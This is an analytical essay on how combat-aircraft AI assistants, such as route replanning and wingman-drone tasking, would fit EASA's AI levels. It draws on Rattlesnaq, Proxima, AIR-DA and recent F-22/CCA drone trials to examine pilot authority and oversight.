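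Paul Smith, a former Typhoon pilot who heads Typhoon strategy at BAE Systems, says in *BAE Systems, Avioniq trial Rattlesnaq AI on Eurofighter Typhoon* (Jennings, 2025) that Rattlesnaq continuously calculates the danger from each threat and combines the results in one picture. Pilots previously did these calculations in their heads, using "complex rules of thumb", while manoeuvring at high g and managing their weapons. Smith's account supports a Level 1 reading because the work the software takes over from the pilot is calculation.

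A second description, in Defence Industry Europe's *Avioniq secures new contract for Rattlesnaq decision support system*, adds that the software works by constantly simulating the enemy's aircraft, weapons and sensors. Pilots can use the resulting picture to navigate safely while improving their approach to a target. Neither account describes Rattlesnaq flying the aircraft or choosing the target. The pilot must still plan a path and decide whether an objective is worth crossing the boundary for.

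Under EASA's definitions, a boundary drawn on a map would be at Level 1A, much like the deviations shown by the landing system. But in *BAE Systems and Avioniq AB together to bring Artificial Intelligence on TYPHOON*, Molinelli (2025) describes an aid that can indicate how to fly the jet to keep out of the zones where enemy weapons could engage it. This aid is still at 1A if it shows only the shape of the safe area, but at 1B if it proposes a heading. Molinelli calls the Typhoon work more modest than tests on Saab's Gripen E fighter, in which an AI system flew combat manoeuvres while the pilot stayed aboard as a safety controller.

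Rattlesnaq may not have an EASA AI level at all, because Issue 02 classifies only systems that contain machine-learning models. Mönch's *Saab enhance their air C2 offerings* describes a related Avioniq product, Rattlesnake, which Saab offers for its air command and control systems. According to Saab, Rattlesnake is derived from a kinematic model of how a missile moves and uses a library of air-to-air missiles. It combines these with radar tracks to estimate the probability that a missile would destroy a friendly aircraft. None of this requires a trained model. Avioniq's chief executive, Mikael Grev, says in the Typhoon announcement that "verifiable AI" allows independent verification of all the information given to pilots, but this does not establish whether any of it comes from machine learning. If Rattlesnaq contains only physical models and explicit rules, it falls outside Issue 02, although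 the planned extension to symbolic AI in Issue 03 might bring it into scope.

The Typhoon trials provide little evidence on how pilots would use such an aid in combat. When the companies announced the work in June 2025, they had carried out technical demonstrations in the simulator at Warton, in Lancashire, and were working on integration with the aircraft. Jennings reported that all the trials up to then had been in a synthetic environment. The announcement has no figures on the accuracy of the boundary, the pilots' workload or how often pilots chose to cross it. However, Osborne, in *Avioniq Pilot Aid Maps Missile Threats To Boost Fighter Survivability*, reported that an undisclosed Western combat aircraft already carries Rattlesnaq, and Defence Industry Europe reported a contract worth about $2 million with an unnamed customer for delivery in 2025.

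Other programmes use similar language about supporting the crew. *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) reports that Dassault Aviation has flown its Rafale fighter with two AI technologies that are meant to support the human crew and could form part of future upgrades. That description is compatible with Level 1B but does not establish it, because a system that carries out tasks on the pilot's instructions also supports the crew, and EASA would put it at 2A.

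A product's name can also suggest a higher level than its functions justify. Engineers at Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested an AI "copilot" in a simulator and on a Learjet 25. It helps pilots diagnose problems in an emergency by quickly finding the relevant information, and Stanford (2026) compares it to an advanced version of "Ctrl + F" search. A tool that finds information would be at 1A, while the "virtual co-pilot" in EASA's examples is at 2B. An authority would have to judge the product by what it shows and what it can do rather than by its name.

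### The pilots' associations and the limits of advice

Halldale reported that the European Cockpit Association (ECA) insists on humans as the sole decision-makers. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), sets out more detailed conditions. It argues that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot should also choose which option to take, if any, and initiate any action. If the AI feeds other automation, the pilot must be able to override it.

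These conditions largely match Level 1B, but they are stricter in one respect: EASA accepts a single suggestion, while the associations demand options. Read strictly, that demand would rule out an assistant that shows only one route, although their phrase "if any" suggests that the freedom to reject it might be enough. The associations are more flexible about automation that acts on an AI system's output. They allow for it, so their position seems compatible with an autopilot flying a route that the pilot has chosen and engaged.

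ECA and IFALPA's main argument concerns responsibility. If a pilot shares decisions with an AI system, it may become unclear which of them is liable, and the associations expect this to encourage attempts to shift the blame. A pilot might follow a poor recommendation because rejecting it would be harder to defend afterwards. They also argue that as long as pilots remain accountable for the outcome, they need a corresponding degree of control. This creates a difficulty for Level 2B, where the pilot stays accountable with only partial authority, but not for Level 1B.

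The associations represent airline pilots and have a professional interest in the outcome, and their paper covers only civil aviation. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and an irreplaceable part of its safety. Neither paper can show that a given combat assistant is at 1B, because both concern how much authority AI should have, while classification depends on what the system can do. The papers are more useful as reasons for an air force to ask for a 1B design.

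Such a design might meet every part of EASA's definition and still fail to keep the decision with the pilot. The main objection to the case for 1B is that advice the pilot has no time to question is in effect a decision. EASA made a similar point in its September 2026 conference paper, where it stated that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

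## The case for Level 2A: the assistant carries out tasks under the pilot's direction

An assistant that turns the aircraft or sends an order to a wingman does more than advise. The argument for Level 2A is that the pilot can still have full authority, provided that the assistant acts only within a division of work fixed in advance.

EASA's description of cooperation fits such an assistant well. In the hypothetical mission, the pilot's goal is to reach the target and return, and the assistant only helps the pilot achieve it. It can do so through displays and switches rather than conversation, because EASA does not treat communication as a central capability for cooperation.

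The predefined allocation pattern at Level 2A can still vary during the flight. On a natural reading of EASA's text, the pattern remains predefined if the ConOps fixes when each change happens. For example, the assistant could manage the route to the target, hand it back to the pilot at a set line on the map and take it up again on the way home. It would go beyond the cooperation that defines Level 2A if it decided for itself during the flight how to divide the tasks. In the DARWIN project, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a display with 19 commercial pilots. The display can divide tasks in this way, assigning them automatically to the human or the assistance systems, for example according to how well the pilot is currently performing.

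### What "directed" means in practice

At Level 2A, the pilot must be able to monitor the assistant's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. To monitor the route task, the pilot has to see that the assistant currently holds it and which plan it is following. To cross-check a change of route, the pilot also needs information such as the new radar's position and estimated reach, the fuel remaining at the target and the previous route. If the map showed only the new route, the pilot would see the decision but have no way to judge it.

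The pilot can intervene only if there is a control to stop the action and the action can still be stopped. The pilot can reverse a turn, though this uses some fuel. A jamming order is harder to take back, because the enemy may locate the wingman as soon as it transmits. If the assistant sends jamming orders itself, the pilot can usefully intervene only before they go out. Orders to hold position or rejoin the fighter are easier to reverse, as a turn is. The case for 2A is therefore easier to make for the route and for some wingman tasks than for jamming.

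EASA defines directed control by what the pilot is able to do, so the pilot does not have to check each decision. This helps the case for 2A, since few combat pilots would examine every change of route. But the pilot must have that ability under mission conditions. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations".

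A design could fail on this point if the assistant revised the route faster than the pilot could check it. If it revised the route every five seconds and the pilot needed ten seconds to judge each revision, checking them all would take two minutes of attention for every minute of flight. The developer could have the assistant keep a route until a new one was clearly better, which might reduce the changes to one every ten minutes. EASA's instruction to classify high-level tasks also helps, because it suggests that the pilot should be able to check the new route as a whole rather than the position of every waypoint.

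EASA's definition of "directed" does not mention instructions from the pilot, although the word suggests them in ordinary English and EASA describes Level 2A cooperation as following "a directive approach". Some researchers have taken 2A to require instructions. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes a 2A system as an agent "capable of completing tasks as requested by the operator" and mentions taking the initiative only at 2B. On that reading, an assistant that reroutes the aircraft without a request does not fit Level 2A.

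A defender of 2A could reply that the pilot can make the request in advance. Before take-off, the pilot might set a rule that the assistant should go around any new missile radar if the detour adds less than five minutes. This reply is strongest when the rule largely determines the result. If a learned model picks one of forty possible detours, the pilot has asked for a detour without choosing which one.

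### Two kinds of system at the same level

EASA places two rather different things at Level 2A. In the approach-configuration example, the pilot decides to land and the system only carries out the steps that follow.

In the other example, the system also decides whether to continue to the runway or "go around", which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. It makes this choice at decision height, the point on an approach where the crew must do one or the other, and then acts on it. The pilot can still go around if the system has decided to land.

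EASA seems to have included both deliberately. It states that at Level 2 the end user can take decisions, and so can the system "under the direction and oversight of the end user". In the conference paper, EASA describes Level 2 systems as performing "automatic decisions or actions under human oversight". A supplier's assurance that the pilot decides is therefore not enough to place a product at 1B. AVweb quotes Kairós Aeroespacial as saying of its FOR-DEC AI system that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The pilot would also remain the decision-maker if an assistant configured the aircraft after the pilot had decided to land.

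EASA gives the pilot full authority in both examples. This is clearly right for the approach configuration, but harder to accept for the landing. A system that continues to the runway without asking has made a decision without the pilot's approval, so it holds some authority under EASA's definition. The rest of the text does not settle the matter, because EASA writes that Level 2 in general involves "a partial release of authority to the system" but also presents taking over some authority as a feature that distinguishes 2B from 2A.

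Two possible readings of "full authority" conflict with EASA's levels. If the phrase means that the pilot can always intervene, it fits EASA's landing example, but the pilot would also have full authority at 2B, where EASA requires the same ability to intervene and calls the pilot's authority partial. The landing example would not belong at 2A if the phrase meant that nothing happens until the pilot approves it.

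A better answer is that the pilot has full authority as long as they can check each of the system's decisions in time to change the outcome. This reading rests on the definition of directed control, which includes the ability to cross-check every decision. The definition of supervised control, which applies at 2B, omits this ability.

The landing decision passes this test easily. It comes once, at a height the crew knows beforehand, and has only two outcomes. The pilot can also judge the question independently by looking for the runway. EASA does not give these reasons, but they would explain the example. Decisions in combat are rarely this clear-cut. How closely they can resemble the landing decision depends on the design, as the route function shows.

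### Replanning a route around a new radar

In every design, the hypothetical assistant responds to a new air-defence radar with the same search for paths that avoid the missiles' reach or limit the time spent within it. The designs differ in what happens after the search. The levels assigned below are an interpretation of EASA's text.

| Design | What happens after the computation | Level |
|---|---|---|
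| Routes drawn | The pilot chooses a route and flies it | 1B |
| Accepted route flown | The pilot accepts a route, and the assistant loads it and has the aircraft fly it | 2A, though some versions could be 1B |
| Automatic change within limits | The assistant changes the route and the aircraft follows it, unless the pilot reverses the change | 2A if the pilot can check each change, otherwise 2B or higher |
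| Timing or objective changed | The assistant also changes the arrival time or the target on its own | Above 2A for a new objective, doubtful for timing |

Drawing routes is the clearest case, because the pilot both selects the route and flies it.

An assistant that flies an accepted route resembles the approach-configuration example. Once the pilot has accepted the route, the assistant turns the aircraft, descends behind a ridge and changes speed, each at the right moment. EASA places the automatic implementation of "a course of actions" at 2A even when the end user takes the decision, and that phrase fits a sequence of manoeuvres better than tuning a radio. Level 1B can still be argued if the assistant only loads an inactive plan for the pilot to engage, but an applicant whose assistant does more should expect 2A.

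The case for 2A depends most on the third design, in which the assistant changes the route automatically. The limits might allow a detour of up to five minutes and 400 kg of extra fuel, provided the fighter stays inside an assigned corridor and above a minimum height and still reaches the same target within its arrival window. The four-minute detour in the hypothetical mission would qualify if it also met the other limits. The shorter route depends on jamming, so the developer could have the assistant propose such routes instead of switching to them automatically. The display would show the old and new routes and the reason for the change, and the pilot could restore the old route with one switch.

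This design fits EASA's description of cooperation quite closely. The pilot's goal has not changed, the assistant has only the tasks it was given before take-off, and the pilot can see and undo what it does. As in the landing example, the system decides and the pilot can overrule it.

The classification is less secure if the aircraft turns before the pilot can check the new route. At 900 km/h, a fighter covers 2.5 km in ten seconds. If it is turning away from the radar, ten seconds on the wrong heading do little harm, and a check after the turn has begun may be good enough. But if the new route passes close to the edge of the missiles' range, those ten seconds could take the aircraft inside it. EASA's definition does not specify whether the cross-check has to come before the action, so an applicant would have to show what harm a late check could do. A pause before the turn would give the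 pilot time to check, but it would then be unclear whether a pilot who does nothing has made a decision.

Wide limits also weaken the case for 2A. With a five-minute allowance, there may be only a few sensible detours, and the pilot can probably tell at a glance whether the assistant's choice is reasonable. With thirty minutes, the assistant could approach the target from the other side, over different defences. The limits would still be fixed in advance, but the pilot would have to redo much of the mission plan to check the result. The assistant would then be deciding in relative independence, which is how EASA describes supervised systems at 2B.

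EASA gives no figure for how much freedom a directed system may have. An applicant could look for one in a simulator by mixing deliberately poor routes with good ones and measuring how often pilots caught the poor ones in time. If pilots missed many of them, the limits on the assistant's freedom would be too wide for Level 2A, even if the ConOps described the pilot as able to intervene.

A pilot who is evading a missile cannot check route changes. The ConOps could therefore suspend automatic route changes whenever the pilot flies by hand. Because this rule is fixed in advance, the allocation pattern would remain predefined. However, the assistant would stop helping with the route just when the pilot was busiest.

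The fourth design adds changes to timing or objective. A new arrival time inside the agreed window raises no new problem. A time outside the window could affect other aircraft, such as a tanker waiting to refuel the fighter or a second formation due to attack at the same minute. The pilot might be able to check the new fuel figure but not the effect on those aircraft, so it is doubtful that this version fits Level 2A, even if the target stays the same.

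Choosing a new target or abandoning the mission is a clearer case. An assistant that replaces the pilot's goal is not helping the pilot to accomplish it, so it falls outside EASA's definition of cooperation. It does not fit 2B comfortably either, because collaboration starts from a "predefined shared goal" and the partners readjust their strategy and the allocation of tasks, not the goal itself. If the assistant chose objectives alone and the pilot could override it only after an alert, it would be closer to 3A. If it proposed a new target and waited for the pilot to decide, it would be 1B or 2A.

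### A civil rerouting assistant built at three levels

Hentati and colleagues provide a civil comparison for the route function. As part of the European project HAIKU, they made three mock-ups, labelled 1B, 2A and 2B, of a cockpit assistant that helps crews reroute or divert an airliner in bad weather. Six airline pilots, who averaged about 9,000 flight hours, worked through a flight from Marseille to Munich in four sets of weather conditions. The pilots set the assistant's priorities by ranking passenger comfort, the airline's profit and their own "cognitive comfort". They could not change the priority given to safety.

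The 1B version offered three routes that all prioritized the pilot's first aim. The 2A version offered a single route when the threat was minor, and otherwise worked like the 1B version. The 2B version offered two routes that balanced the three aims differently. In every version, the pilot could ask the assistant to load the chosen plan into the flight management system, the computer that holds the aircraft's route.

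These labels do not match the level boundaries in Issue 02. All three versions wait for the pilot to choose a route and then load it, so they differ mainly in how many routes they offer and how they select them. EASA accepts even a single suggestion at 1B. If a 1B system may also load a plan on request, there is no clear reason to classify the "2A" version above the "1B" version. If it may not, both are at 2A. Hentati and colleagues worked from EASA material dated 2023, before the final text of Issue 02, which may explain part of the mismatch.

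The pilots rated the 1B version the most useful and the 2A version the least, although all three versions scored above 5 out of 10. They reached decisions fastest with the 2A version. Hentati and colleagues suggest that pilots may have accepted its single route even when another would have suited them better. The study used six pilots and a simple mock-up, so these results are only trends, and the researchers did not test them statistically.

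The finding still matters for a combat assistant that flies an accepted route. A developer might offer only one route to save the pilot time. If pilots accept it mainly because the display shows nothing else, they formally make the decision but may not have cross-checked anything. Showing the old route and one alternative beside the recommended one would add a few seconds and make the check more meaningful.

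### AIR-DA and the JARVIS project

AIR-DA, the Airborne Digital Assistant, is a more developed civil system. It is one of three assistants in the EU-funded JARVIS project; the other two are for air traffic controllers and airport operators. Collins Aerospace, which coordinates the project, developed AIR-DA with Boeing, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* from CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. CORDIS describes AIR-DA as a step toward flights with reduced crews or a single pilot, which would require the assistant to take over or lighten work that a second pilot now does.

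DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in its iSIM cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Each pilot faced three flight situations, once with and once without the assistant. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA followed the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. In the cruise it supported the pilot's situation awareness and decisions, and later it helped prepare for arrival and landing.

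The researchers recorded workload, situation awareness and the pilots' strategic decisions about the rest of the flight. They also asked the pilots how much they trusted the system, and used eye tracking to follow the pilots' attention. The eye-tracking data could be especially useful for classification, because they might show whether pilots look at the assistant's output long enough to check it. Since each pilot met every situation twice, familiarity could explain part of any improvement, unless the researchers varied the order.

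DLR announced the trial in November 2025, before it had evaluated the data, and gave no results. Neither DLR's announcement nor the CORDIS article assigns AIR-DA an AI level. CORDIS lists a validation report and a regulatory document for each of the three JARVIS solutions, and these documents are the most likely places to find the results and any declared level.

Descriptions from within the project differ. In CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, the coordinator, Stefano Riverso, says that the assistants "collaborate" with humans, which in EASA's vocabulary would mean 2B. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where twenty practitioners working on JARVIS described their current applications as "a clever tool delivering information", which sounds more like 1A. Some doubted that 2A and 2B were enough to describe teaming,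 and one asked whether an AI teammate was desirable. The paper swaps EASA's terms at one point, calling 2A "collaboration" and 2B "cooperation".

AIR-DA's functions are a better guide to its level than these descriptions. Its help with clearances resembles EASA's radio-frequency example, and its support for decisions in the cruise is at 1B if the pilot carries them out. Preparation for arrival is the function most likely to raise the level. If AIR-DA only reminds the pilot of the steps, this function is no higher than 1B. If it sets the flaps and landing gear itself once the pilot has decided to land, it matches EASA's approach-configuration example, and the whole assistant is at least 2A.

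## The case for Level 2B: the assistant shares authority with the pilot

An assistant kept at Level 2A may have to stop changing the route when the pilot starts to evade a missile, because the pilot can no longer check the changes. The case for Level 2B is that a fighter pilot needs help most at moments like this, when there is no time to direct the assistant, and that nobody can schedule these moments in the ConOps before take-off. According to this argument, an assistant that is useful in a fight has to take some decisions without waiting for the pilot, and take on and hand back tasks as the fight develops. EASA places a system with those abilities at Level 2B.

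The wingmen strengthen the argument. A pilot with two of them has three aircraft to position, and the wingmen keep moving while the pilot looks elsewhere. Suppose one wingman's jammer fails near an enemy radar. If the assistant needs approval for every new order, the wingman will stay exposed and do nothing useful until the pilot has time to respond.

However, usefulness does not determine the level. An air force could keep the assistant at 2A by accepting less help from it, but a developer who promises help under pressure will probably end up describing a 2B system.

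### Partial authority in practice

Under supervised control, the pilot can stop any action but may be unable to cross-check every decision, because the assistant makes some of them in what EASA calls "relative independence". Suppose the nearer wingman's jammer fails while the pilot is turning hard to defeat a missile. The assistant orders the other wingman to stop searching and start jamming. The pilot hears a tone, sees a symbol change on the display and can cancel the order, but has no time to consider whether the second wingman is close enough to be effective. The assistant has authority over this decision because it gave the order without needing anyone's approval.

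EASA does not specify how much independence counts as "relative". Its passage on the boundary with Level 3A requires that, at both 2A and 2B, the end user be able to intervene in every "decision-making and/or action implementation". The "and/or" means the jamming example could still fit Level 2B, since the pilot could stop the action without having examined the decision. This reading is harder to apply when an order does harm at once, as jamming can by revealing the wingman's position. In such cases, the developer could have the pilot authorise jamming before the fight begins and let the assistant choose which wingman does it.

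The pilot can share authority over some tasks and not others. In its virtual co-pilot example, EASA writes that Level 2B partially reduces the pilot's authority "for certain tasks". A combat pilot could share authority over the wingmen while keeping full authority over the route and the target.

The fixed allocation scheme also limits what the assistant can take on. At the start of the mission, the pilot might direct both wingmen. When the missile appears, the assistant takes over both. Afterwards, the pilot takes back the wingman that is jamming and leaves the other to the assistant. The allocation pattern changes twice within the same scheme. In the hypothetical design, the scheme excludes weapon release, so the assistant cannot take it over, however busy the pilot becomes.

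Each of these handovers must happen at a definite moment, because EASA does not let the pilot and the system hold the same task at once. If the display does not clearly show who is directing a wingman, the pilot could order it to jam just as the assistant recalls it.

### Proxima, EASA's virtual co-pilot

When it wrote Issue 02, EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research, so the AI task force of its Scientific Committee devised Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large transport aeroplanes with a single pilot. Proxima is meant to allow the kind of teamwork that two human pilots have now. EASA presents it as a first description of the full potential of 2B systems.

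The use case follows the order of EASA's objectives and begins with the end users. The main user is the pilot in command, who needs additional training but whose role stays close to that of a captain in a two-person crew. Air traffic controllers are also end users. Their work does not change, but they have to know they may be talking to an AI system, and they should tell the pilot if they doubt it is working properly.

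The high-level tasks fall under four headings: fly, navigate, communicate and manage systems. Proxima can configure the aircraft, including lowering the landing gear. It can also make entries in the flight management system, handle communications, and identify and manage failures. To adjust its support, it tracks what the pilot is doing and what the displays show, and estimates the pilot's workload and physical and mental state. It also checks whether it has decision-relevant information that the pilot cannot see.

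EASA then gives a scenario in which a pilot is flying alone from Paris to Frankfurt. During the approach, the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand, which requires constant attention to the controls. Proxima monitors the aircraft, the pilot's state and any deviation. Depending on what it detects, it can interpret information, start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to the controller.

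A table then lists possible interfaces. Some are familiar, such as speech, touchscreens and gestures. Others measure the pilot's grip on the controls, sweat, pupil size, blinking, and heart or brain activity.

EASA classifies Proxima as Level 2B on the grounds that it uses natural language and has the features of collaboration, including shared goals and real-time changes in task allocation.

The scenario transfers well to combat. EASA chose it to keep the pilot busy flying manually, and a fighter pilot evading a missile is in the same position. The pilot would fly while the assistant managed the wingmen and perhaps some of the radio traffic. This is the best support in Issue 02 for calling a combat assistant a collaborator.

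Proxima is less useful as a precedent for a particular design. The scenario does not identify a decision that Proxima takes without approval, or a task that passes from the pilot to Proxima at a given moment. The reasons for the classification mostly repeat the definition of 2B, so they do not show an applicant what evidence would be enough. The text is also inconsistent. The autopilot fails, yet Proxima goes on to monitor "the still functioning" autopilot. The expected benefit includes help with radio frequencies in poor audio, which seems to come from EASA's Level 1B example. The use case stops after the classification and does not include a safety assessment.

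Proxima's methods of judging the pilot's state might also work poorly in a fighter. Physical effort and high g can raise the heart rate whether or not the pilot is overloaded, and a mask and visor hide much of the face. An assistant could instead look for signs in the pilot's behaviour, such as an unacknowledged warning or a wingman without orders. But a pilot may ignore a wingman on purpose, so the assistant could misread these signs too.

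### Four ways to task the wingmen

How strongly the wingman function supports a 2B classification depends on who chooses each task and what must happen before an order goes out. The levels in the table are an interpretation of EASA's text.

| Design | Who chooses the tasks | What the pilot does before an order goes out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot assigns each task | The pilot | Selects the wingman and the task | 2A at most |
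| Pilot states an intent, assistant proposes | The assistant proposes, the pilot decides | Approves the proposal | 2A, or 1B if the pilot also sends the orders |
| Assistant assigns and reassigns within limits | The assistant | Nothing | Usually 2B, with an argument for 2A |
| Assistant also takes over the pilot's tasks | The assistant, including for tasks the pilot held before | Nothing | 2B |

Suppose again that a new missile radar appears and the pilot has about twenty seconds to use the shorter route. If the pilot assigns each task, they select the nearer wingman, select "jam" and point to the radar. The assistant works out where the wingman should fly and when it should transmit, then sends the order. This fits 2A because the pilot makes the decision and the assistant carries out the steps that follow. If conventional software works out those steps, they do not count toward the AI level.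 The pilot must then repeat these selections for the other wingman, so selecting items from a display takes up much of the twenty seconds.

A pilot can work faster by stating an intent. The pilot might select "suppress this radar until we are past it", and the assistant would propose that the nearer wingman jam while the other searches for further radars. The pilot could accept this, swap the two aircraft or ask for another proposal. The assistant has no authority in EASA's sense because no order goes out until the pilot approves it, although the exchange resembles collaboration, especially in ordinary speech.

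That changes if the ConOps treats the pilot's stated intent as approval for whatever assignment follows. The hypothetical assistant has five tasks, so there are 25 ways to assign one to each of two wingmen, and 625 ways with four wingmen. Many would be absurd, but several might satisfy the same intent with very different levels of risk to the aircraft, and a pilot who has approved only the intent has not chosen among them.

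An assistant that assigns and reassigns tasks within limits needs no approval for individual orders. The limits might keep the wingmen inside a given area, preserve enough fuel for the return and allow jamming only against types of radar that the pilot selected before take-off. Within these limits, the assistant could switch a wingman from searching to jamming and back several times a minute.

EASA associates Level 2B with dynamic task allocation, meaning allocation between the end user and the system. This constant reassignment of wingmen is therefore not proof of 2B. When a wingman switches from searching to jamming, its task changes, but the assistant still directs it, so the division of tasks between pilot and assistant could stay the same from take-off to landing. The argument for 2B has to rest on authority. The assistant makes decisions without approval, and makes them too often for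 the pilot to check each one.

An applicant that wanted 2A could respond by citing EASA's use case on an automatic taxi system under study at Boeing. The system receives a clearance by radio, plans a route across the airport and drives the aircraft along it once the crew has confirmed the route. The crew can override the system at any time, except that it reads the clearance back to the controller without separate approval. The use case describes the crew's authority here as only partial, which matches 2B, but still classifies the system at 2A because it resembles 2A in all other respects. Under this approach, one or a few features of a higher level should not raise the level of the whole system. This is hard to reconcile with EASA's rule that the highest capability determines the level.

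The comparison with a readback supports a lower level for an assistant whose independent orders are minor, such as telling a wingman to hold position a little farther back. It is much weaker when the assistant can send a wingman to act as a decoy, because that order exposes an aircraft to attack and may change what the enemy does next. A readback only repeats someone else's instruction, and the crew can correct it. Directing the wingmen is also one of the assistant's three main functions, so its independence there is hard to treat as an isolated feature. Given EASA's instruction to assume the higher level in case of doubt, most versions of this design belong at 2B.

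The clearest 2B design also takes over tasks from an overloaded pilot. Suppose the pilot is personally directing one wingman when a missile launch forces a hard turn. The assistant detects that the wingman has had no orders for fifteen seconds, announces that it is taking control of the wingman and moves it out of danger. After the turn, the assistant reports what it did and offers the task back. The division of work between pilot and assistant changes in real time, at a moment no one set in advance.

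If a rule in the ConOps gave the assistant control of the wingmen whenever the pilot flew by hand, an applicant could still describe the task allocation as predefined. That argument is weaker when a learned model estimates the pilot's workload and triggers the takeover. The pilot must also be able to refuse or reverse the takeover. An assistant that kept control of the wingmen because it assessed the pilot as unfit to direct them would exceed the authority EASA describes at 2B.

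A takeover also makes one of the conditions for supervised control harder to meet. The pilot and the assistant are supposed to share situation awareness while the assistant acts independently, but a pilot in a hard turn may lose track of the wingmen just as the assistant starts to direct them. A short report at the end of the turn can restore that shared awareness, but the longer the pilot goes without it, the harder it becomes to describe the pilot as supervising.

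### Fighter pilots directing drones in flight

The US Air Force has moved quickly from demonstrations with a substitute drone to flights with aircraft from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing drones to fly with crewed fighters. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an MQ-20 Avenger through a mock mission over Nevada in October 2025. General Atomics, which makes the drone, paid for the flight. The pilot controlled the drone through a tablet-like interface, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*.

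In a later test from Edwards Air Force Base, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly combat air patrols and carry out simulated engagements. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the test used the latest version of the government's reference autonomy software. Singsit's *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (2026) reports that another demonstration at Edwards extended remote command to the F-35 and tested a beyond-line-of-sight data link.

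The first such flight with a drone from the programme itself took place in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A drone made by Anduril. The drone's autonomy software then carried out the directives, which involved manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside the programme's two drone types during the summer but had not controlled them.

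In every F-22 flight, one pilot directed one drone. The pilot decided what the drone should do, and the software handled at least part of how to do it. This is closest to the design in which the pilot assigns each task, although a broad directive could also leave the software some tactical choices. With only one drone, nobody had to decide which aircraft should jam and which should search. The flights support the technical side of the case for 2B because they show that software can carry out a pilot's broad instructions, but they did not test shared authority over several wingmen.

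A flight reported in November 2026 came closer in one respect. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that drones from the programme flew together for the first time under Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, and executed tactics for air combat beyond visual range. Software that coordinates several aircraft in a fight could take over much of the task assignment. To classify the software, an authority would also need to know who chose the tactics, who could change them during the flight and how quickly.

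The programme has kept weapons under closer control. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In its notice of the test, the US Air Force emphasised that humans retain oversight of weapon release. Before the firing, engineers had checked in simulation that the drone carried out the operator's commands precisely, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. That is evidence that the drone follows commands reliably, which matters for Level 2A. A Level 2B assistant would also need evidence that it makes good decisions without a command.

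The largest gap is in data about the pilots, with no known public figures from these flights on workload, mistaken commands or how often a pilot had to correct a drone. Yet the case for 2B is essentially that directing several wingmen in a fight is too much work for a pilot who does not hand over some decisions. A simulator study could test this by giving the same pilots one, two and four wingmen under each of the four designs, and recording lost aircraft, late orders and bad orders that the pilots failed to stop. If pilots managed two wingmen well by stating an intent and approving a proposal, the case for giving the assistant more authority would be weak for a fighter with two wingmen, though it might be stronger for larger groups.

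### Where Level 2B ends

In EASA's drone-fleet example of Level 3A, the operator has limited oversight and steps in only after an alert, whereas a 2B supervisor can intervene in every action. A fighter pilot with several wingmen resembles both in part. The pilot is close to the fight and can follow it, but supervises the wingmen remotely and sees them only as symbols on a display. EASA associates 3A with "remote monitoring", so being in a cockpit does not guarantee that the pilot's supervision of other aircraft stays at 2B.

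The number of wingmen matters mainly because each one requires some of the pilot's attention. Suppose the assistant gives each wingman two new orders a minute in a fight, and the pilot needs five seconds to notice an order, understand it and stop it if necessary. Two wingmen would take up 20 seconds of every minute, four would take 40, and six would take the whole minute. Well before that point, a pilot who also has to fly and survive would stop following individual orders and wait for alerts.

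On a quiet patrol, six wingmen might each need a new order only once in ten minutes. Following them would take the pilot three seconds a minute, so the pilot could easily supervise all six. A fixed maximum number of wingmen would therefore be a poor boundary. Because the AI level is static and reflects full capability, the applicant would have to justify 2B for the busiest situation the ConOps allows.

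The assistant could reduce the pilot's load by presenting six wingmen as two groups with one task each. The pilot could then monitor "suppress the northern radars" without following each aircraft, which fits EASA's instruction to classify at the level of high-level tasks. But the pilot also has to be able to intervene at that level. If the pilot could only approve of the group's conduct or dissolve the group, they would have little ability to intervene in every action.

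The pilot's controls help distinguish Level 2B from Level 3A. The operator in EASA's example terminates a flight, which is an emergency measure, and a pilot whose only control is a recall button is in much the same position. A pilot who can give any wingman a different task at any time, with or without an alert, has the powers of a 2B supervisor. EASA expects 2B systems to give alerts too, so alerts alone do not move a system to 3A. The system moves toward 3A when the pilot can no longer intervene usefully until an alert arrives.

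A lost data link could leave the pilot unable to stop a wingman. The hypothetical wingmen have conventional autopilots and do only what their last order requires, so no learned model would be making decisions beyond the pilot's control. A wingman with its own learned tactics, if the applicant counted it as part of the system, could keep choosing actions with no way for the pilot to stop it. Requiring it to leave the area and hold position when the link fails would limit its independence, but would also give the enemy a simple way to drive it off.

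The pilot may also lose consciousness in a high-g turn. EASA lists detecting incapacitation among Proxima's abilities and still classifies Proxima at 2B, although an unconscious pilot cannot supervise it. EASA does not explain what Proxima may do alone in that case. A combat assistant could safely hand the aircraft to a conventional recovery system and order the wingmen to rejoin. An assistant designed to continue the mission without a conscious pilot would need a Level 3 classification.

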